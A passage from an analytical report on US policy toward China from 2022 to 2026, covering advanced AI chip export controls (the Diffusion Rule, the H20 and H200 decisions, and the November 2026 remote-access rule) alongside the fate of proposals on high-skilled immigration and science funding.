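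The evidence best supports the view that officials designed the chip clause mainly to limit advanced AI, which they regarded as a military technology, and used legal tools developed for other cases. The supercomputer clause has a longer history and would make sense without any belief in scaling. Nobody outside the government can tell how much each reason mattered to the departments that had to agree, some of which may have done so because of the nuclear case alone.

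### Why the rule stopped short of a full ban

Taken literally, the goal of "as large of a lead as possible" would have justified banning far more than BIS did. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview from November 2025, Sullivan gave three reasons for the administration's restraint. It expected China to retaliate, possibly by withholding rare earths, metals that American industry needs for magnets and electronics. It also had to win over allies, American companies and officials who disagreed. And it wanted ordinary commercial trade to continue below a set threshold. Sullivan called this approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies.

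Sullivan defended the restraint by pointing to 2025, when President Trump imposed tariffs of 145 percent on Chinese goods and China retaliated hard. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how China would have responded to a wider chip ban in 2022, because the tariffs covered nearly all trade and the chip controls only a small part of it. Sullivan conceded that the government had not moved fast enough to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths, and that the exemption for chips with slower links "didn't make sense".

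### China's objection and the American reply

Chinese officials describe the controls as containment and suppression, as Sullivan acknowledged on The Cognitive Revolution. A commentator made a related case in November 2022 on the website of CGTN, China's state broadcaster. Responding to Sullivan's speech and the new US National Security Strategy, Lamb (2022) attributed a "Cold War mentality" to the strategy. (The column carried a note that the views were the author's own.)

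The objection has force because China could use the chips for many purposes. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a magazine feature, points out that the controls could affect research on disease and climate as well as weapons. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pressed Sullivan on this, arguing that the case for the controls had shifted from denying China specific military uses, to denying it frontier models, to making sure America could run ten times as many AI "workers". He said an ordinary Chinese person might reasonably ask whether the United States was trying to deny them an AI doctor. He also compared the controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor.

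Sullivan answered that the United States was withholding only the most advanced chips and machines, and that China also restricted exports. He saw a tension between two claims that critics tended to make together, that the controls might provoke a war and that they didn't work. This does little to answer Labenz, who thought the controls would work for at least a few years. A policy that eventually fails can still do enough damage at first to provoke a response.

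Sullivan said that the government did not want to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients and did not expect the controls to do so. But he accepted that the same chips served civilian and military purposes, and argued that China's military-civil fusion left no enforceable way to sell them for civilian use alone. That is a serious argument for a broad control, but in making it he also conceded part of the objection. A Chinese hospital that wanted to import A100s faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

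Administration officials described the goal in different ways. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department enforced the controls, told The Wall Street Journal near the end of Biden's term that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble* recounts that she called export controls mere "speed bumps".

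## What became of the talent and research funding proposals

When the NSCAI delivered its report in March 2021, Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo sorted its proposals by political difficulty in *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire*. He thought a technology council chaired by the Vice President would be easiest, because President Biden could create it by executive order, and that spending on chips and research would be harder. The talent proposals would have to address immigration, which he called "the third rail in American politics".

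Sheehan was right about immigration but not about the council, which Biden never created. Congress did find the money for chip factories.

| Proposal of 2021 | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technology council under the Vice President | Biden did not create it | – |
| Subsidies and a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories | Congress funded the subsidies and passed a 25 percent credit | August 2022 |
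| Green cards outside the caps for STEM doctorates | The House passed an exemption; the final law omitted it | February to July 2022 |
| Employment-based green cards doubled to 280,000 | Congress left the number at about 140,000 | – |
| Second National Defense Education Act | Congress did not pass it | – |
| Broader criteria for the O-1 visa | The immigration service issued new guidance for STEM fields | January 2022 |
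| Reissue of unused green cards | More than 300,000 remained unused | March 2025 |
| National Technology Foundation | Congress backed a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation instead | August 2022 |
| National AI research infrastructure | The National Science Foundation opened a pilot | January 2024 |
| Digital Service Academy | Congress did not create it | – |
| Allied limits on lithography machines | Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls | 2023 |

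### The green card exemption of 2022

On February 4, 2022, the House passed the America COMPETES Act by 222 votes to 210. The bill exempted people with STEM doctorates from the green card caps and created a visa for entrepreneurs, both of which the NSCAI had requested. Only one Republican voted for it. The vote is weak evidence of Republican views on green cards for scientists, because the bill ran to almost 3,000 pages and also dealt with trade and climate.

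The Senate had passed its own competition bill in June 2021, by 68 votes to 32, without the exemption. While negotiators worked on combining the two bills, about 50 former national security officials urged them in a letter to keep the exemption. Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that handles immigration, did not want immigration changes in the bill. Democrats held 50 seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, so they could not risk losing the Republicans who supported chip subsidies. The negotiators dropped the exemption. In late July the Senate passed what became the CHIPS and Science Act by 64 votes to 33.

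The exemption would have let new doctoral graduates avoid the long queue for green cards. In *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, Neufeld (2025) writes that immigration law has hardly changed since 1990 for green cards and 2000 for work visas. He counts more than a million approved petitions waiting for the roughly 60,000 green cards that go each year to workers chosen for their skills or jobs. At that rate, the queue would take about 17 years to clear even if nobody else joined it. The cap on each country makes the wait much longer for some people, and an Indian with an advanced degree can expect to wait more than 100 years.

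Neufeld's example of lost talent is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who studied at Caltech and MIT and went home when he could not get a green card. Arikan later invented polar codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data, which Huawei used in its 5G technology. The United States lost an outstanding researcher, but his departure is a less convincing explanation of how China gained 5G technology, because he published his work and Huawei's engineers could have read it wherever he lived.

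The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), written by a committee at the Defense Department's request, made recommendations much like those of the NSCAI. It recommended that Congress pass a law modelled on the 1958 education act and create a new, uncapped category of green card for experts in fields vital to government agencies. The Association of American Universities' summary, *New Report Says U.S. Needs to Step Up in Global Competition*, highlights the committee's finding that the United States still had no government-wide strategy for recruiting foreign scientists.

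### Authorised and appropriated science budgets

Congress usually funds a programme by first authorising spending, which sets an upper target, and then appropriating money that an agency can spend. The CHIPS and Science Act did both for chips, appropriating about $52 billion, but it only authorised spending for science.

The act authorised $81 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the computer science research at American universities. The table shows the amount for each fiscal year in billions of dollars.

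| Fiscal year | Authorised | Appropriated | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 49% |

Over the four years Congress authorised about $62 billion and provided about $37 billion. Under the act, the budget was meant to rise by half between 2023 and 2026, but it fell by about a tenth, before adjusting for inflation. One cause was the June 2023 agreement to raise the federal debt limit, in which Congress and Biden capped most annual spending for two years. The caps did not affect the chip subsidies because Congress had already appropriated them.

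Congress backed a directorate within the NSF instead of the National Technology Foundation that the commission had proposed. The commission wanted the foundation's budget to reach $20 billion in 2026, more than twice what Congress gave the entire NSF that year.

### What the Biden administration did without Congress

In January 2022 the administration used its discretion over immigration rules. The immigration service explained how scientists and engineers could qualify for the O-1 visa and for the "national interest waiver", which lets a person apply for a green card without a job offer. The Department of Homeland Security added 22 fields to the list of those in which foreign graduates can work in the country for up to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT), a work permit attached to the student visa.

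These measures made it easier to apply, but they could not increase the number of green cards. A researcher with a national interest waiver still has to wait for a green card in a capped category. The O-1A visa, which covers science and business, has no cap, but Neufeld estimates that it accounts for only about 10,000 visas a year. Employers registered more than 358,000 workers for the 85,000 capped H-1B visas in spring 2025.

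Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists and consider other changes, including an update to Schedule A. Schedule A lists occupations with too few American workers, and employers hiring for them can skip the usual search for an American candidate. By March 2025 the Labor Department had not added any STEM occupation to the list, according to the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025). The list covered only nurses and physical therapists, and officials had not updated it since the 1990s. A pilot that let H-1B workers renew their visas without leaving the country ended in April 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office.

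In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that made admitting highly skilled AI workers a national security priority. He directed the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use all their legal authority to bring in people who could strengthen the country in AI and semiconductors. He also asked his economic advisers to study the market for AI talent in the United States and abroad. The memorandum was close to the NSCAI's position, but Biden signed it less than three months before leaving office, and it could not change the caps either.

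### The clause on "U.S. persons"

One clause of the October 2022 controls restricted people directly. If a Japanese company sent a Chinese factory a machine made without American technology, BIS had no authority over the shipment, but the clause required an American manager in Shanghai who arranged the delivery to have a licence.

US citizens, green card holders and American companies needed a licence to ship or service items that they knew a Chinese factory would use to make logic, DRAM or NAND chips above the rule's limits. They also needed one to arrange for someone else to do so. The requirement applied even to items otherwise outside American export law, and it took effect on October 12, five days after BIS released the rule. BIS later explained that the requirement did not cover clerical work.

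Congress had given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited grounds for such a restriction. The 2018 export control law covers Americans' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. BIS therefore relied on its argument that advanced chips help people design nuclear weapons and missiles. Officials could not have used commercial AI as the legal basis for this clause, whatever they thought about language models.

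Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, for the American Institute of Physics, that staff in China were suddenly at risk of breaking the law. ASML immediately told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of NAND memory. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

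Many of these executives were born in China, trained in the United States and then recruited back. They could leave their jobs, apply for a licence with little hope of getting one, or give up their American status. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had become a Chinese citizen again by 2025, according to its annual report.

In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans from the clause's licence requirement if they worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. An American engineer at ASML no longer needed a personal licence for work covered by the clause, though Dutch law and other American rules could still restrict it. The exemption did not cover Americans employed by Chinese companies.

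The clause probably left Chinese factories short of experience in the first months, when they lost both their own staff and their suppliers' engineers. Its later effect is harder to measure, because the same factories were also losing access to machines and parts. Because BIS could restrict green card holders' work in China, the clause may also have made a green card less attractive to engineers who hoped to work there one day. The NSCAI had wanted to draw such engineers to the United States by giving out more green cards.

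### The H-1B fee and the new lottery

The commission had treated skilled immigration as a source of national security. But in a September 2025 proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), President Trump wrote that employers had used the H-1B visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign labour and had "undermined both our economic and national security". He barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers paid $100,000.

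The fee applied only to workers outside the United States, so a company did not have to pay it to hire a foreign student who had just graduated from an American university.

Courts disagreed about whether Trump had the power to impose the $100,000 H-1B fee. On December 24, 2025, a federal court in Washington upheld it as part of the president's broad authority over the entry of foreigners, and an appeals court agreed to hear the challenge quickly, according to Jackson Lewis' *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court*. Another federal court struck the fee down on June 8, 2026. On July 24, a second appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed, without ruling on whether it was lawful, according to Maurer's *Appeals Court Blocks $100,000 H-1B Fee for Now* (2026). In September, Trump extended the entry restriction until September 21, 2027, but the government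 could not collect the fee.

The administration is also trying another route. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, officials proposed a fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the annual cap, wherever the worker lives. They described it as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, it would raise

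85,000 × $103,265 ≈ $8.8 billion a year

Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap and would not pay the new fee. The 2025 fee did apply to them, and their petitions provide the best measure of its effect. In the first eight months, their initial petitions for workers who would collect visas at a consulate fell by 91 percent, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). The fall may partly reverse, because some of these employers may have delayed hiring while they waited for the courts to rule.

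There was no such fall in the capped visas. Employers filed enough petitions to fill all 85,000 places for the year that began in October 2026, as the immigration advocacy group Forum Together notes in *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026). The fee did not apply to many of the applicants because they were already in the country. Its measured effect therefore fell mainly on research institutions hiring from abroad, which the NSCAI would have wanted to help.

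The administration also changed who gets the capped visas. Until 2026 the immigration service chose among registrations at random. Under a Department of Homeland Security (2025) rule that took effect on February 27, 2026, a worker gets one to four entries in the lottery, depending on how the offered pay compares with local pay for the same kind of job. Officials said this would favour more skilled workers, and it probably does on average. No advocate of talent policy had defended the purely random selection it replaced. But a new doctoral graduate often starts on a lower wage level than an experienced programmer and so gets fewer entries, even if the graduate is more likely to make a discovery.

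### Students and science agencies

Most foreign researchers come to the United States first as students. In fall 2025, the number of new international students fell by 17 percent from a year earlier and the number of international graduate students by 12 percent, according to the Institute of International Education's *Fall 2025 Snapshot on International Student Enrollment* (2025). The total number of international students, including graduates working under Optional Practical Training (OPT), fell by only 1 percent.

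The total changed slowly because it includes people who arrived years earlier. The number of graduates on OPT rose by 14 percent after several years of strong graduate enrolment. That number will fall later, when the smaller entering classes finish their degrees. Andrews and Shaffer likewise argued in *New Data Show Significant Declines in International Student Enrollment* that the figures did not yet reflect the full effect of the administration's policies.

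The restrictions probably caused much of the decline. Among institutions whose new enrolment fell, 96 percent cited concerns about visa applications and 68 percent cited travel restrictions, according to Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US*. But new enrolment had also fallen the previous year, before Trump took office, and the drop in graduate students continued an earlier trend. The figures also cover all subjects, so they do not show how many future AI researchers stayed away.

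In August 2026 the government restricted internships during a degree, so international students may now take one under their visa only if their programme requires it of every student. Forum Together reports that Harvard, MIT and other universities paused some approvals. The Department of Homeland Security has also sent the White House a draft rule on fees for Optional Practical Training (OPT). The text is not public, but press reports put the fee at about $100,000. An employer might pay that for an experienced engineer, but would be much less likely to pay it for a graduate who can stay only one to three years.

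The administration has tried to shrink the science agencies as well. For fiscal year 2026 it asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion. Congress cut it by about 3 percent instead. The NSF had more freedom over individual awards, and in spring 2025 it cancelled more than 1,500 grants. That year it offered 1,500 graduate research fellowships, down from more than 2,000 in 2024. The commission had asked for 5,000 additional doctoral fellowships over five years.

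### Why chip policy moved and talent policy did not

Deadlock in Congress is the simplest explanation for why the talent proposals stalled, and the 2022 vote counts support it. BIS could issue its chip rule without a vote in Congress, but a green card exemption needed the support of 60 senators. Congress had also protected export controls from the kind of lawsuit that later stopped the H-1B fee.

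But the executive branch left much undone that did not depend on Congress. The Labor Department could have added AI occupations to Schedule A. The Defense Department uses only about 30 percent of the 100 special H-1B visas set aside for researchers on certain joint projects, according to the Institute for Progress. These were small opportunities compared with lifting the caps, but an administration that considered talent its scarcest input would presumably have used them.

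Buchanan and his colleagues worked so hard on chips because they believed in the importance of compute. That belief does not explain why the talent proposals failed. Grassley's objection had nothing to do with scaling laws, and Sullivan was still praising foreign talent three weeks before the rule came out. The administration could have had both policies if the talent proposals had received enough votes.

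Cost only partly explains why chip controls fared better than the talent and research proposals. The controls required almost no federal money, which made them easier to adopt than a large research programme, and the shortfall at the NSF fits that explanation well. But Congress also rejected the green card proposals, which would have cost little, while spending $52 billion on semiconductors. The chip subsidies had support from both parties, helped by a recent chip shortage and the prospect of new factories in many states.

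The green card proposals failed because of immigration politics, and the science funding proposals failed because Congress limited annual spending. Both had stalled or were about to stall when BIS issued a rule that needed neither votes nor money. There is no sign that anyone in the government compared the benefits of additional researchers and additional chips and decided in favor of chips.

### The case that talent policy continued

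Talent policy may look weaker than it was because so much of it is routine and brings people in gradually, while a new chip rule makes news immediately. The United States did not need a new law to keep admitting students, issuing uncapped visas to university researchers or paying for doctorates. About three-quarters of the foreign students who earn science and engineering doctorates at American universities are still in the country five years later, according to National Science Foundation figures that Forum Together cites. Two-thirds of the companies on Forbes's 2019 list of the 50 most promising American AI startups had an immigrant founder, and most of those founders had first come as students.

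The 2022 guidance and the 2024 memorandum also show that the Biden administration never abandoned the aim. It even exempted foreign engineers in the United States from the chip rule's new licence requirement for China.

For the years up to 2024, this view is largely right about what officials wanted and how many people came, but it is less persuasive about strategy. The commission had warned that the existing system was inadequate and had not proposed maintaining it. The system also showed signs of strain well before 2025. The Institute for Progress reports that the share of foreign students applying for another immigration status after their degree has fallen by more than 30 percent since its peak in 2007. In a CSET survey of people with AI doctorates who had left the country, a third called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision.

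Since 2025, continuity has been much harder to argue for. The visa caps are still full and most foreign graduates still stay, but the administration has used its discretion mainly to make entry more expensive. Other governments have noticed, and Canada announced in its 2025 budget that it would create a faster immigration route for H-1B holders.

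## The chip rules of 2025 and 2026

Chip policy changed much more often than talent policy after 2024, and the government both tightened and loosened its controls. Between January 2025 and November 2026, it wrote and then dropped a worldwide rationing scheme for AI chips. It blocked sales of Nvidia's main chip for China, allowed them again, and then made it possible to sell China a chip nearly seven times as fast. Finally, it restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

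### The AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls covered one country, and the 2023 revision extended them to several dozen. Five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups.

| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No quota |
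| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | A quota for each country, with several exemptions |
| China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP), the score it had introduced in 2023. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, scores about 15,832:

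790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the quota. Companies that met security standards could apply for permission to build larger data centres. A company from the United States or a close ally could get one authorisation for sites in many countries, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

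The rule also controlled model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Someone who copies the weights gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, with exemptions for companies based in allied countries. The rule did not cover models with published weights, since anyone could already download them.

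The two limits can be compared. If an H100 sustains a third of its rated 16-bit speed, or 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a country that put its whole quota into one cluster would need

10^26 / (50,000 × 3.3 × 10^14) ≈ 6 million seconds

to train a model at the threshold, which is about 70 days. The quota would therefore have allowed a country to train a model of that size, but in practice many buyers would have shared the chips over three years, while American companies were planning clusters of hundreds of thousands.

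The AI Diffusion Rule relied more heavily on compute than any earlier rule. BIS used compute to decide how much AI capacity each country could have, where American cloud companies could build data centres, and which trained models needed a licence. The quotas were meant to make it harder for Chinese companies that could not import chips to buy them through middlemen in countries such as Malaysia, or to rent them there. But they also treated friendly governments as security risks. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American allies had protested against the rule, and the government did not fully work out its planned replacement.

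### The H20, from April to August 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision ended sales of the A800 and H800. Its TPP of 2,368 and performance density of about 2.9 together put it just below the level at which BIS required notice of a sale, so Nvidia could sell it without asking for permission.

The chip had about 15 percent of the H100's processing score but faster memory, which matters for inference. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, memory speed limits a chip serving one user to

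4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second on the H20

3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second on the H100

When a chip serves many users at once, each read of the model's parameters can serve all of them, so processing speed matters more. The H20 was still much better at running models than its score suggested, because the 2023 test did not count memory speed.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia disclosed that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, the concern behind the 2022 supercomputer clause. The requirement covered any chip whose memory or links to other chips were at least as fast as the H20's. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to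 a trade agreement under which China would supply rare earth magnets.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement was also hard to reconcile with the security argument for export controls. A payment to the Treasury would not reduce the harm if the H20 helped China's armed forces, and the government had little reason to restrict the chip if it didn't help them.

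The agreement led to few sales. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 revenue for the quarter ending in April 2025, but only about $50 million for the quarter ending in October. Chinese regulators had questioned the company about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on January 15, 2026. The rule set limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory speed.

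| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| **Limit for case-by-case review** | **Below 21,000** | **Below 6,500** |

The 2022 limit of 4,800 still determines which chips need a licence, and the H200 scores more than three times that. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed only how officials would judge the applications. It expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

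To get case-by-case review, a seller has to meet these conditions:

- **Supply:** The sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips.
- **Quantity:** Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, stay at or below half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States since the product's launch.
- **Users:** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them over the internet. The seller gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries.
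- **Security:** The seller describes how the buyer will physically protect the chips.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory checks a sample from each shipment in the United States.

Under the quantity condition, Chinese customers could receive 500,000 H200s if American customers had received a million. That is about ten times the three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given India. The cap also applies to each product separately, which rules out chips made only for China, such as Nvidia's much slower H20, because they have no American sales.

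The testing condition means that an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it goes to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from anywhere else. Bringing the chips through the United States also let the government collect its share as an import tax, which the Constitution allows. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of these chips, exempting those for American data centres.

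If the buyer rents the chips out, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer that rents H200s from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do, though the rule does not address that case.

The rule also treated Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries more strictly than their offices in China. An application to send H200s to a company in Shanghai could get case-by-case review, while an application to send them to the same company's data centre in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial.

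The number of H200s that reached China is much harder to determine than the number the rule would allow. Federal law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders depend largely on what chip companies tell their investors. The H20 shows that few chips can be delivered, even with Washington's permission, if Beijing objects.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally train a model on chips it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion that export law does not cover providing computing power over a network. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

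The rules treated owning chips abroad differently from renting them. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten that part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did. The guidance did not change the rules on renting chips from an independent data centre.

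BIS closed most of that gap with an interim final rule released on November 16, 2026. The rule controls the chips rather than the rental. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. Officials review applications case by case, so renting from an independent company can get a more favourable review than owning the same chips through a foreign subsidiary.

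"Significant" means a TPP of more than 12 million, in one data centre or in several that operate as one. That is about 758 H200s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

758 H200s running at a third of their peak 16-bit speed can perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly six times the compute used to train GPT-3. At that rate, reaching the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 13 years. The limit therefore leaves room for research and modest models but would prevent a developer from training a very large one at a single site without a licence.

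The limit constrains inference less than training. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each one. Training one large model across those sites would be difficult, and connecting them to do so might make them count as a single data centre. Inference is easy to divide among sites because answering each user's question takes only a few chips. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

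The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that shops and social media companies show their users. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat. But a chip that recommends videos can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on the data centre's operator knowing what its customer is running.

The rule made three other changes:

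- **Five more countries:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly.
- **Chip factories:** Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS gave them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to place orders through a company abroad.
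- **The Diffusion Rule:** BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights.

All five countries had been in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule. The administration rejected quotas for most of the world, then returned to licensing for the places where it thought Chinese companies were most likely to get chips.

Press accounts disagree about the rule's scope and dates. The rule applies to data centres in any country and depends on where the customer has its headquarters, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places the restricted data centres in countries under arms embargoes. The rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it, although the Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from publication,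 until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that he had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was legal. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If even a small share of those chips went to China, they would be worth more than the $50 million in H20s that Nvidia sold there in autumn 2025.

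The scandal may have affected the timing, but it can't explain a 132-page rule that lawyers had expected for some time. Disagreement inside the government probably mattered too. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) relays CNN's reporting of a Situation Room meeting that month in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick. Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen that happen before.

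### From military modernization to "Super Intelligence"

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its controls mainly by citing China's military modernization, and a later BIS statement still described the restricted chips as "critical for military advantage". The Diffusion Rule focused more openly on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time. It set a limit, measured in training compute, that applied to the model itself, regardless of who had trained it.

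The November 2026 rule combines the two purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, and that such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. Chhabra and Buchanan held much the same view in 2022.

The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to write a legal definition, Stanciuc reported at the end of September (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). BIS was able to release its rule before the 60 days were over because the chip limits, as in 2022, did not depend on a definition of AI.

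The H200 rule departs furthest from the earlier reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule's conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead, but a narrow one would satisfy the January standard. The 50 percent cap would let Chinese companies buy one H200 for every two sold in America.

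### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Lutnick made the bluntest case for sales in July 2025, when he said on CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Engineers write software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another takes time. The argument is that Chinese developers will keep writing for Nvidia chips as long as they can buy them, so Huawei will have fewer customers to fund its next chip and fewer engineers to find faults in its hardware. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese revenue on research.

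The government makes a broader version of the claim on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, where it argues that whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. However, that page is about exports to allies and partners. The argument is a good one for selling chips to Brazil, but it doesn't support selling them to a rival without further reasoning.

Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan to keep China dependent on imported chips supplied a version of that step, but it relied on strictly controlling chipmaking machines and refusing military buyers. Chinese chipmakers have since bought a lot of equipment, and the Chinese government has promised to support the industry whatever Nvidia does. It can let companies buy American chips for urgent work while requiring them to use domestic ones elsewhere. Its objections to the H20 suggest that it understands the danger of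 dependence as well as Lutnick does.

Opponents of sales argue that compute is the input China lacks. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading supplier, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If that was right, a licence for 500,000 H200s would have added more computing power than Huawei could produce in a year, and a Chinese developer would have had it at once. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

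Supporters of the H200 rule can answer that the H200 is no longer among the most advanced chips and that American customers come first. The supply condition does protect American customers, but it does little to limit China. Although it blocks most exports when chips are scarce, it lets Chinese companies buy up to the cap when chips are plentiful. Their computing power then grows even though no American company has lost an order, and a government that cares about the size of its lead has to count those chips.

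Whether the US should refuse to sell H200s depends largely on how soon Chinese factories could replace them. If those factories are only a year or two behind, refusing gives up revenue for a short delay and helps Huawei. But if they remain far behind because they cannot get the best lithography machines, sales would supply China with chips it could not replace with its own. Kessler's estimate suggests that Chinese factories were far behind in 2025, but Kessler was an official defending the controls, and production that year is a poor guide to production the next.

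The timing of American decisions has further weakened the dependence argument, because a customer is less likely to become dependent on a supplier it might lose. Chinese companies lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it three months later. In July 2025 Lutnick defended the sales partly by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Five months later Trump approved the sale of a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. A Chinese buyer who saw this would have good reason to stock up on Nvidia chips while helping Huawei develop a replacement, which would serve neither the Americans who want to restrict China's computing power nor those who want to keep China dependent on American chips.

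### Congress and the talks with China in December 2026

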